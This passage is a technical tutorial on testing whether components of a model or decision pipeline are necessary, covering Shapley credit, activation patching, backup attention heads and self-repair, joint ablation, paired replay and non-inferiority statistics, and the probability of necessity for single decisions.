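The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result among the components that produced it. It is the average amount that a component adds when the tester installs the components one after another, taken over every possible order. With two retrievers there are two orders. Installed first, the keyword search raises accuracy from 0.55 to 0.89. Installed second, it raises accuracy from 0.89 to 0.90. Its Shapley value is

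$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.89 - 0.55) + (0.90 - 0.89)\big] = 0.175$$

The meaning search gets the same value, and the two add up to the joint loss of 0.35.

This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't determine whether either retriever is necessary. Here are three pipelines in which both retrievers have a Shapley value of 0.175:

| How the retrievers combine | Neither | Either alone | Both | Loss from replacing one |
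|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each backs up the other | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Their effects add up | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.90 | 0.175 |
| Each needs the other | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, each retriever is necessary in the last two pipelines but not in the first. The tester can tell the pipelines apart by subtracting the two single losses from the joint loss. This difference, called the interaction, is 0.33 for the pipeline with backups, zero for the additive one and −0.33 for the one where each retriever depends on the other.

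### Noising and denoising

With matched inputs, activation patching can run in two directions between a clean input, which the model handles correctly, and its corrupted partner. Noising copies a component's value from the corrupted run into the clean one. Denoising copies its clean value into the corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows how the two can disagree, using a component C that depends on A and B:

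| Arrangement | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both A and B | Breaks the output | Changes nothing |
| OR: C needs only one of them | Changes nothing | Restores the output |

The two retrievers are close to an OR arrangement. Emptying one while the other works lowers performance by 0.01, but restoring one when both are empty raises it by 0.34. With two components, the Shapley value is the average of these two effects, so it can't show whether the arrangement is more like AND or OR.

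*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, lists noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, makes the same link. These labels are reliable only for the component tested, with the others left unchanged. In an OR arrangement, noising correctly shows that neither A nor B is necessary on its own, but it doesn't show what happens when both are replaced. A tester who doesn't know the arrangement should run both tests.

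### Backup heads in language models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example of backup in a language model. The researchers found a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2-small uses to supply the recipient's name in the kind of sentence that Li and Janson later used. Three of these heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers replaced the name movers' outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated people, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

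They also found that the model could lose any one of its feed-forward blocks except the first and still do the task well. When it lost every feed-forward block after the first, it could not do the task at all.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups work, using the difference between the model's logits for the right and wrong names. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores to probabilities. Removing the three name movers changed the average difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them along with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

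McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole attention layers, and named it after the mythical monster that grew new heads. They gave a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's original answer. Two things happened:

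- A later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than before.
- Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less.

These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. They appeared in the Chinchilla model even though its developers had trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. So dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the source of backup heads, can't be the general explanation.

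Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of one kind of prompt. In their main experiment, they replaced each head of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, with its output on unrelated text, and averaged the results over a million tokens. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

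The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the correct word's logit. If a head adds 0.5 and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it made up for only part of the loss, and it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so replacing the head raised the logit.

Perhaps 30% of this self-repair happened without another component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. For one head in a smaller model, on the tokens where it mattered most, this happened 91% of the time when resampled values replaced the head's output and every time when zeros did. The choice of replacement value can therefore create some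 of the apparent backup.

### Backups or released brakes

An outcome can survive a replacement even when no spare component has stepped in. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like self-repair is opposition that was already there. If one component pushes an answer up and another pushes back in proportion, removing the first also removes the pushback.

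They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured the contribution E of other units further along in the model. Their claim is that for each unit r,

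$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If a spare unit switched on only after a failure, its response would stay flat and then rise at some point. A unit that always responds in proportion to the signal gives a straight line, with a negative slope γ if it opposes the signal. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. In the GPT-2-small name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also responded in proportion, all with negative slopes. The evidence is strongest for the true-or-false task, where the researchers had chosen units linked to words like "true" and "wrong".

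A joint replacement can separate the two explanations in a simple case. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to the correct answer's lead.

| | Original lead | Component set to zero | Both set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brake cancels 70% of whatever the component adds | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A backup adds 0.7 if the component is missing | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Replacing the component alone lowers performance by 0.3 in both cases. Also replacing the second part causes no further drop if that part is a brake, but a further drop of 0.7 if it is a backup.

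Freezing the second part at its normal output is less informative because the lead falls whether that part is a backup or a brake. A frozen backup adds nothing, and a frozen brake keeps subtracting 0.7. Gong and colleagues found that after the name movers were removed, freezing the heads they had identified as backups sharply reduced the right name's lead. This shows that the heads' response matters, but not whether they act as backups or brakes.

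Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found signs of both in the name task. They write the harm H that reaches the output as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here D is the direct contribution lost from the damaged heads, R is the release of known suppressor heads, B is the net response of all other heads and feed-forward blocks, and N is the effect of the final normalization. When the researchers zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL, repair came to 0.97 logits, of which R accounted for 0.32 and B for 0.51. Since B is a net total, some of it may also come from the release of suppressors they had not identified.

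In a comparison of six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, the model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55 logits after a direct loss of 0.5, slightly more than it had lost. After the same direct loss, the model with 12 billion parameters still had a net loss of about 0.38. Suppressors normally subtracted about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had much less suppression to release. A tester who finds a component unnecessary in a small model therefore can't assume that the same kind of component is unnecessary in a larger one.

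### How much single replacements miss

Mueller argues that interpretability research systematically misses redundant causes. Most of its causal tests change one component and watch the output. If two neurons each push a later neuron close to its maximum, removing either one has little effect, and the tester may discard both. In cases of preemption, the backup acts only when the main component doesn't, so tests miss it until someone removes the main component. Some kinds of information may be stored more redundantly than others, in which case the missed causes wouldn't be a random sample.

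The main reply is that effects in neural networks usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference. Mueller concedes this and notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were examples of preemption. McGrath and colleagues also point out that compensation is typically incomplete, so replacing a single component usually still has a detectable effect.

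Even when components' effects are additive, replacing them one at a time can mislead if the test allows a tolerance. If 20 components each add half a percentage point of accuracy, every one of them passes a test with a tolerance of one point, yet replacing them all lowers accuracy by 10 points. Mueller notes a related problem in research on circuits, where researchers measure continuous effects but then keep only the components above some threshold. So even if true overdetermination is rare, finding that components are individually unnecessary doesn't show that they can be removed together.

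### From single replacements to the smallest set

Testing every combination is rarely possible. GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and $2^{144}$ possible sets. A tester can start with the cheap tests and continue only where the results call for it:

1. **Replace each component alone.** Any component whose best stand-in costs more than the tolerance is necessary. The others are only candidates for removal.

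2. **Replace all the candidates together.** If the outcome stays within the tolerance, the pipeline needs none of them and the search can stop. Otherwise, split them into groups and test each group to narrow down where the loss comes from.

3. **Test pairs and groups that might share a job**, such as components with similar inputs or outputs. Compare each joint loss with the sum of the single losses. A larger joint loss suggests backup, while an equal one suggests that small effects are adding up.

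4. **Search for the smallest set that must stay.** Replace one component, keep the replacement if the total loss is still within the tolerance, and continue from there. Always compare with the original pipeline, because comparing with the previous step would let small losses accumulate.

5. **Repeat the search in different orders.** In the rulebook pipeline, a search that starts with the keyword retriever replaces it and keeps the meaning search. Starting with the meaning search gives the opposite result. Both sets are as small as possible, so the honest conclusion is that one retriever must stay, and it can be either.

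A search that removes components until no more can go may still leave a larger set than necessary. If one component could do the work of two others, a search that removes it first will keep the other two. Only an exhaustive search guarantees the smallest set, but trying several orders makes a poor result less likely. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a systematic order for neural networks, which starts at the output, tests each incoming connection, and then repeats the process for the components behind the important connections.

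For the third step, Gong and colleagues offer a shortcut for testers who already know the main components. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. With the three name movers as the main components, this takes 284 evaluations instead of thousands. Known backups ranked above other heads 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when, in place of the name movers, they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was not simply picking out heads that matter in any damaged model.

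The shortcut works best for preemption, where the main component is active and the backup is inactive. If two components overdetermine the result, a search over single components may find neither, so the tester has no main component to remove first. Mueller's suggestions for such cases include injecting a component's active value where it is normally inactive, as denoising does, and searching over sets of components.

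### Making parts removable in any combination

Parameter decomposition makes joint replacement part of how researchers divide up a model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weight matrices into many pieces, each the product of two vectors. For every input, a separate network predicts which pieces matter. The method then requires those pieces to reproduce the model's output both on their own and in combination with any of the others.

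The method can label components unimportant only if removing any combination of them leaves the result unchanged. If two components back each other up, the result changes only when both are removed, so the method has to label at least one of them important, although the requirement doesn't determine which. If two components cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing just one changes the result. The method therefore has to label both important.

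Components can be removed in a vast number of combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. They couldn't test every combination, so they trained the decomposition on random partial removals and on removals optimised to do as much damage as possible. On average, only 205 pieces mattered at each position in a text.

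The decomposition also lost some of the model's performance. Its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 under random removals, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. Some combinations of pieces also could not be removed without greatly changing the predictions. A search for damaging removals produced a KL divergence from the original model's predictions (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete resistance to such searches would be desirable, but the claim that the pieces are "removable in any combination" holds only approximately, and mainly for combinations that nobody has searched hard to find.

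## Counting the changes and setting a tolerance

Replacing one component or a group of them gives the tester two lists of decisions on the same cases, one from the original pipeline and one from the altered pipeline. The lists almost always differ somewhere, so the tester has to work out how much of the difference comes from the stand-in and whether the loss is small enough to ignore.

### Running both versions on the same cases

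In a paired replay, the tester runs both versions on the same inputs with the same randomness. Before installing a stand-in, the tester should install the original component with the same code and check that the pipeline still makes its recorded decisions. Any difference here comes from the test software. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, tested when one language-model agent can do without another's message. For one check, they moved each question's answer options down by one position. They first ran the altered code with a shift of zero, and it reproduced the stored answers exactly.

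The tester also has to keep the versions of everything else the same, including the code that extracts the answers. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answers to a set of maths problems, and the measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output.

Each component should have its own seeded stream of random numbers. If all components share a stream, a stand-in that draws fewer numbers shifts the draws for every later component, which can change decisions for no interesting reason. (Matching the randomness within one generated answer takes more care.)

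The records need a case number that links each case's outcomes under the two versions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers recorded the outcome of every case but didn't link the cases across conditions, so they could only compare the averages of three runs. Linking the records would have allowed a much stronger test without more model calls.

Fixed seeds don't make a language model fully repeatable. Even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most probable next word, the same prompt can give different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The rounding then differs slightly, which can change the model's choice between two words with nearly equal probabilities. Some software avoids this. According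 to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of one model, but this reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%.

Most testers therefore have to measure the noise by running the unchanged pipeline several times. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) did this with 12 combinations of runtime settings. If two runs of the original pipeline disagree on 40 of 2,000 cases, and the original and altered pipelines disagree on 50, most of those 50 changes may have nothing to do with the stand-in. The tester should measure the noise in the decisions, since different wording is harmless if the decision stays the same. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about controlled business processes. If the noise is large, the tester can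 run each case several times with each version and compare the averages for each case.

### Losses, gains and McNemar's test

Suppose a tester runs a pipeline on 2,000 cases, with these results:

| | Stand-in right | Stand-in wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 1,770 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 180 |

The stand-in loses 30 correct decisions and gains 20, so accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.5%, a net loss of 0.5 percentage points.

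McNemar's test checks whether a net difference like this could be due to chance. It uses only the 50 cases where exactly one version is right. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of these cases would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would have a probability of about 0.20. The difference is therefore not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

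A non-significant difference doesn't show that the component is dispensable, because a small test can miss a large loss. With 100 cases, 6 losses and 2 gains, accuracy falls by 4 points, but the p-value is 0.29 and the true loss could plausibly be more than 8 points. Someone who treated "not significant" as "no loss" could find any component dispensable by testing it on few enough cases.

A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) presents a set of puzzles in English and Korean and compares each model's accuracy in the two languages. McNemar's test found a difference for four models, but the paper calls these results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent" because all four differences were below 5 points, well within its 10-point margin.

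### Testing against the tolerance

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the stand-in is too costly, and the data have to refute it. With L for the true loss and d for the tolerance, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: L \ge d \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: L < d$$

Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new diagnostic test is at most a stated margin worse than the standard one, as *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes.

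To apply the test, score each case as 1 if the stand-in loses a correct decision, −1 if it gains one, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the net loss. Let $p_b$ be the share of cases lost and $p_c$ the share gained. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give the variance of a single score as $p_b + p_c - (p_b - p_c)^2$, so the standard error of the net loss over N cases is

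$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_b + p_c - (p_b - p_c)^2}{N}}$$

In the example, $p_b$ is 0.015 and $p_c$ is 0.010, which gives a standard error of 0.35 points. The 90% confidence interval is 0.5 ± 1.645 × 0.353, or about −0.08 to 1.08 points. This interval leaves 5% on each side, so comparing its upper end with the tolerance is a test at the 5% level:

- At a tolerance of 2 points, the whole interval lies below the tolerance. The stand-in is good enough, and the component is dispensable.
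- At a tolerance of 1 point, the interval extends past the tolerance. The test is inconclusive, because the true loss could be on either side.
- If the whole interval lay above the tolerance, this stand-in would have failed, but another might still succeed.

Pairing narrows the interval considerably. If the tester had used a separate set of 2,000 cases for each version and found the same accuracies, the interval would run from about −1.1 to 2.1 points, and the test would be inconclusive even with a tolerance of 2 points.

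The keyword count in the triage office is a less certain replacement than it looked. It lost 30 decisions and gained 25 on 1,000 cases, so the interval for its net loss runs from −0.7 to 1.7 points. The office can't yet conclude that the true loss is below one point.

An equivalence test also rules out a difference in the other direction. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests the null hypotheses L ≥ d and L ≤ −d. The stand-in passes if the 90% interval for L lies entirely between −d and d. Necessity concerns only losses, so a non-inferiority test is normally the right one. Equivalence matters for measures that can go wrong in either direction, such as the share of cases marked urgent.

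The formula for the standard error is unreliable when few decisions change. If none change, it gives zero, as if the result were certain. But an exact calculation for no changes in 2,000 cases shows, at 95% confidence, that the stand-in could still change up to 0.15% of decisions.

### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance should depend on how much harm a loss of accuracy would do. An office that decides 100,000 cases a year and allows a loss of one percentage point accepts up to 1,000 more wrong decisions a year. The tolerance should also be smaller than the effect the tester wants to rule out. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a tolerance of 5 points and acknowledges that this was the same size as the effect in question, so passing the test could not rule out that effect.

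A tolerance can also be too large for the component. If replacing the component with a constant lowers performance by only 1.5 points, every stand-in passes at a tolerance of 2. The tester can avoid this by requiring the stand-in to keep a stated share of the component's contribution, such as half.

Small changes to the tolerance can reverse the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared different rules for sending words to specialised parts of a language model. With a tolerance of 0.02 in the model's prediction loss, 5 of 10 pairs of rules counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all 10 did. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest tolerance that the data support, which would be 1.08 points in the example. Readers can compare that figure with their own tolerance, but they still have to choose one to decide whether the component can be removed.

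Many researchers never state a tolerance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model, which takes less memory to run, is as good as the original, and found that none gave a numerical tolerance in advance. Researchers who choose one later should at least say so, as *PRISM* (2026) does in a study of models that call software tools.

### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends on how often the two versions disagree and on how far the true loss is below the tolerance. Singh gives a formula for a true difference of zero, which extends to a true loss δ:

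$$N = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \,\big(p_b + p_c - \delta^2\big)}{(d - \delta)^2}$$

The figure 1.645 sets the error rate at 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test. If the versions disagree on 2.5% of cases, as in the example, these are the approximate numbers needed:

| True loss | Tolerance of 1 point | Tolerance of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,550 | 390 |
| 0.5 points | 6,180 | 690 |
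| 0.9 points | 154,000 | 1,270 |

For a tolerance of one point, 2,000 cases would have been enough if the stand-in were as good as the original, but not if it is actually half a point worse. A tester who gets an inconclusive result can add cases, ideally up to a total planned in advance, or report the interval. Raising the tolerance until the stand-in passes would make the test impossible to fail.

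Singh presents the formula as giving 80% power for an equivalence test, but when the true difference is zero it gives only about 60%, because the result has to pass a test against both the upper and lower limits. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula raises the power to 80% and requires about 39% more cases.

A harder test set can need fewer cases. By Singh's formula, at a margin of 2 points, the typical comparison of a compressed model with its original needs 2,164 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. It needs only 749 from GPQA, a harder test, because the two versions disagree on 4.8% of GPQA questions, compared with 14.0% of MMLU questions.

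The net change in accuracy is a poor measure of how much two models disagree. Across 1,707 comparisons, Singh found that the median share of questions whose correctness changed was about five times the median net change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Kübler and colleagues point out that a tester can save money by dropping cases on which the versions are almost certain to agree, since those cases contribute nothing to the comparison. The tolerance then has to increase. If the tester drops half the cases and none of them contained changes, a loss of 1 point on the full set becomes a loss of 2 points on the rest.

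### Related cases, many components and many stand-ins

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 2,000 cases are really 200 letters in ten slightly different versions each, and the pipeline treats all versions of a letter alike. The tester then has only 3 independent losses and 2 gains among 200 cases. The loss is still 0.5 points, but the interval widens to about −1.3 to 2.3, and the stand-in no longer passes at 2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error for related questions. With $D_i$ for the score of case i and $\bar D$ for the average score, it is

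$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}} \Big(\sum_{i \in \text{group}} (D_i - \bar D)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum lets related cases reinforce each other. Another way to estimate the interval is to resample whole groups repeatedly, an option in the software library *evalci* (2026). Repeated runs of the same case also belong in one group.

Testing many components creates a different problem. Suppose a tester checks 20 components, each of which truly costs exactly the tolerance. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so on average one will, and the tester may remove it. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. *PRISM* does this for five equivalence claims by using 98% intervals instead of 90% ones. The correction has to count every test, including the ones that the tester doesn't report. The single claim that all 20 components pass needs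 no correction, because even one bad component would have only a 5% chance of passing. (That claim still concerns replacing them one at a time.)

If the tester tries several stand-ins and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss, that measurement will usually be lower than its true loss. Suppose ten stand-ins all have a true loss of 1 point, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.35 points. The lowest of the ten measured losses will average about 0.46 points. The tester should therefore choose and tune the stand-in on one set of cases and test only the selected one on another.

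Choosing the best version separately for each case exaggerates the benefit even more. Li and colleagues compared three versions, one with no message and two with different kinds of message. They calculated how much accuracy would rise if someone could pick whichever version answered each question correctly. They then replaced the messages with changes that carried no relevant content, such as reordering the answer options or sending a message about another question. When matched to the real messages on how often answers changed, these replacements reproduced a median of 76% of the gain. Most of the apparent benefit of having several versions could therefore arise without any useful message.

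### Rare cases where the component matters

An average can hide a component that does its work in a few cases. Suppose a component handles 20 of 2,000 cases, or 1%, and the pipeline gets 18 of them right. With a stand-in, it gets 8 right. The loss is 10 decisions:

| Cases | Original right | Stand-in right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 that use the component | 18 | 8 | 50 points |
| The other 1,980 | 1,782 | 1,782 | 0 |
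| All 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,790 | 0.5 points |

The overall loss is the loss within the 20 cases multiplied by the share of cases that use the component. Even a stand-in that got all 20 wrong would lose only 0.9 points overall. With a tolerance of one point, the component would count as unnecessary whatever replaced it.

The tester should therefore set a separate tolerance for the cases that reach the component, and collect enough of them to test it. If the two versions disagree on 30% of these cases, showing that the loss is below 5 points takes about 740 of them, even when the true loss is zero. A random sample would need about 74,000 cases to include that many, so looking for them deliberately takes much less work. A few cases are not enough to rule out rare but disastrous mistakes. If a stand-in makes no serious mistakes in 20 cases, its true rate of serious mistakes on such cases could still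 be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With no serious mistakes in 300 cases, that limit falls to about 1%.

The tester should name the important groups in advance. Someone who searches through dozens of groups afterwards will probably find one where the stand-in did badly by chance. If some mistakes are much worse than others, the tester can also weight each mistake by how serious it is, but the result then depends on those weights.

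### Skipping another agent's message

Li and colleagues applied many of these rules to a decision pipeline in which a helper agent writes background information and a receiver agent reads it and answers a question. They wanted to let the receiver answer alone whenever it was confident enough. Their tolerance was that at most 5% of the answers given without the message should differ from those of the original pipeline. This test needs no answer key, because it compares the answers with each other and not with the truth. It works as follows:

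1. On one set of questions, measure the receiver's confidence before it sees the message, and set 20 candidate cut-offs. The last one always skips the message.
2. On a second set, count how many questions each cut-off would skip, n, and how many of those answers change, k.
3. Accept a cut-off if a true change rate of 5% would give k or fewer changes with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. Use the accepted cut-off that skips the most. If none passes, always send the message.

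With 20 cut-offs, the chance of accepting a bad one is at most 2%. In one setting, a cut-off skipped 800 questions and 21 answers changed. If the true rate of change were 5%, the average would be 40 changes and the probability of 21 or fewer would be 0.0006, so the cut-off passed.

In the main experiments, 8 of 18 settings passed. The smallest pair of models never passed, because the message changed about half of its answers on two of the three question sets and the receiver's confidence didn't reliably predict which ones. Always skipping the message failed in all 14 settings where the researchers compared it with their method. In one of these, only 12 of 448 answers (2.7%) changed, but 448 questions were too few for that rate to pass at the strict level of 0.001. That failure doesn't show that the receiver needs the message on more than 5% of questions.

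The method also failed on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The message changed 19.3% of the answers, but the researchers measured the receiver's confidence after it had worked out its answer. By then it was only restating a number, and its confidence was nearly always at the maximum.

A limit on changed answers doesn't protect a small gain in accuracy, since a few changes could wipe it out. In two later experiments, the researchers therefore also required that skipping lose a correct answer on less than 1% of all questions. They fixed every rule before seeing any output that would decide the result. Both experiments passed on questions that the models tested had not yet been run on:

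| | Three agents, skipping the one that verifies | Two larger models, skipping the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,000 | 744 |
| Share skipped | 39.9% | 68.4% |
| Changed answers among those skipped | 5 of 798 | 2 of 509 |
| Accuracy without the agent | 63.80% | 90.32% |
| Accuracy with the agent on every question | 76.60% | 92.88% |
| Accuracy with selective skipping | 76.35% | 92.88% |

The verifying agent added 12.8 points on average, but the pipeline didn't need it on two-fifths of the questions. These results apply only to the way the researchers arranged the agents. The final agent could get two useful facts only through the verifier's message. On a separate set of questions, the final agent got 93.2% right when it read the facts directly, compared with 77.5% for all three agents together.

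The other evidence is weaker. In each of eleven further tests on new questions, the upper end of the 95% interval for the change rate was below 5%, but only four of the tests had a pass rule fixed in advance. The result of one test also depended on which code read the answers: 11 of 1,047 answers changed with the researchers' own code, and 54 of 1,044 (5.2%) changed with the official code for that type of message.

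The 5% limit also applies only to the average over all skipped questions. On a test covering 14 subjects, 37 of 1,069 skipped answers changed in one setting, including 12 of the 72 in engineering. When the researchers required each subject to pass separately, the share of questions that could skip the message fell from 40.5% to 11.1%. They also say that their intervals for differences in accuracy don't support claims of equivalence or non-inferiority.

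### What a report should state

Singh proposes that every equivalence claim come with a margin, a paired test, the number of changed results, the sample size required and the results for each case. For a replacement test, a report should state:

- the outcome measure, where the cases came from, and how many of them are independent
- every stand-in the tester tried, how the tester chose the best one, and what else the tester retuned
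- the tolerance, the reason for it, and whether the tester fixed it before seeing results
- whether the test software reproduced the original decisions, and how often two runs of the unchanged pipeline disagreed
- the number of decisions lost, gained and otherwise changed, as well as the net loss
- the confidence interval for the loss, the number of cases the test needed, and the number of tests run
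- separate results for the cases that reach the component and for any other group where mistakes are costly
- the versions, settings and seeds, with the decisions of both pipelines on every case

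## Necessity for a single decision

The half-point loss with the stand-in is an average over many cases, so one applicant can't learn from it whether the triage office would have decided their case differently without the language model. Because gains and losses cancel in an average, some correct decisions may have depended on the language model even when the net loss is zero.

### The probability of necessity

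Pearl's probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. Let x mean that the original component is in place and x′ that the stand-in is. Let y be a success and y′ a failure. With $Y_{x'}$ for the outcome that the same case would have had with the stand-in,

$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = y' \mid X = x,\, Y = y)$$

(Actual causation asks whether some change to the component would have mattered. The probability of necessity asks about one named stand-in.)

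The formula combines two outcomes that nobody can usually observe together. As Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, explain, no experiment can reveal how many deaths among treated patients would not have happened without the treatment, because the same person can't both receive it and go without. Success rates alone therefore give only a range. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out its limits in 2000:

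$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{P(y) - P(y_{x'})}{P(x, y)}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(y'_{x'}) - P(x', y')}{P(x, y)}\right)$$

Here $P(y_{x'})$ and $P(y'_{x'})$ are the success and failure rates when the tester installs the stand-in on every case. The other terms, which come from ordinary records, are the overall success rate, the share of cases where the component was present and the pipeline succeeded, and the share where the component was absent and the pipeline failed.

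Suppose a pipeline always uses the component and succeeds on 80% of cases, compared with 75% when the tester installs a stand-in. Then P(x, y) is 0.80 and P(x′, y′) is zero, so

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.75}{0.80} = 0.0625 \le PN \le \frac{0.25}{0.80} = 0.3125$$

The probability that a given success needed the component lies between 6.25% and 31.25%. Counting 100 cases shows where the limits come from:

| Result on the case | Fewest that needed the component | Most that needed it |
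|---|---|---|
| Succeeds only with the component | 5 | 25 |
| Succeeds either way | 75 | 55 |
| Succeeds only with the stand-in | 0 | 20 |
| Fails either way | 20 | 0 |

Both columns have 80 successes with the component and 75 with the stand-in. If we assume that the stand-in never succeeds where the component fails (monotonicity), the lower limit is the exact answer. This is a strong assumption for software, and it fails in the triage example, where the keyword count got 25 cases right that the language model got wrong.

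The success rates determine how narrow the limits are. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) tested two agents that look for a pill in the left or right arm of a maze. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the type of floor matched the pill's position, while agent B had trained on all combinations. The researchers then moved the pill at random. Agent B turned left 99.6% of the time with the pill on the left and 0.4% of the time with it on the right. By the formula, at least 99.6% of its left turns towards the pill would not have happened if the pill had been on the right. Agent A turned left 53.6% of the time with the pill on the left and 52.7% with it on the right, so for agent A that share could be anywhere between 2% and 88%.

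Splitting the cases into groups can narrow such a range. On one type of floor, agent A turned left 99.6% of the time, averaged over both pill positions. If the two positions were equally common, at most about 1% of its left turns there can have needed the pill.

### Running the same case twice

A tester can run the same case through a pipeline with and without a component, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment under identical conditions. Causal theorists represent this comparison as a twin network, two copies of a model that differ in one change and share every outside influence. If the pipeline is deterministic, the tester can make the comparison by paired replay and count how many cases fall into each of the four kinds, instead of only bounding those numbers.

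In the triage example, the pipeline was correct in 90.0% of cases with the language model and 89.5% with the keyword count. Based on these accuracies alone, anywhere from 5 to 105 of the 900 correct decisions could have needed the language model. Replaying the cases with the keyword count identified the 30 decisions (3.3%) that did, so the probability that any single decision needed the model becomes 0 or 1.

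The same calculation works for mistakes. The original pipeline got 100 cases wrong, and the keyword count would have got 25 of those right. For an applicant who received a wrong decision, there is therefore a 25% probability before the replay that the choice of scorer was to blame. The replay shows whether it was.

To test whether the scorer is necessary for a single decision, the tester has to name one stand-in in advance. Otherwise, if the class of stand-ins contains the constants "urgent" and "routine", one of the two will be right on any given case, and the scorer would never count as necessary for a single decision, even though each constant does badly overall.

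Direct replay settles the question when three things hold:

- **The tester can restore the state the pipeline was in just before the component acted.** This includes its memory and any files or databases it had changed.
- **Everything downstream can react to the change.** A stored customer conversation doesn't meet this condition, because the customer's next message was a reply to what the original pipeline wrote.
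- **No randomness is left uncontrolled.** Déletang and colleagues achieve this by making every random event in the agent and its environment a function of one seed. Their simulator can then rewind a run to any step, change something, and continue along a new branch.

When one of these fails, the tester may have nothing better than the bounds.

### What counts as the same randomness

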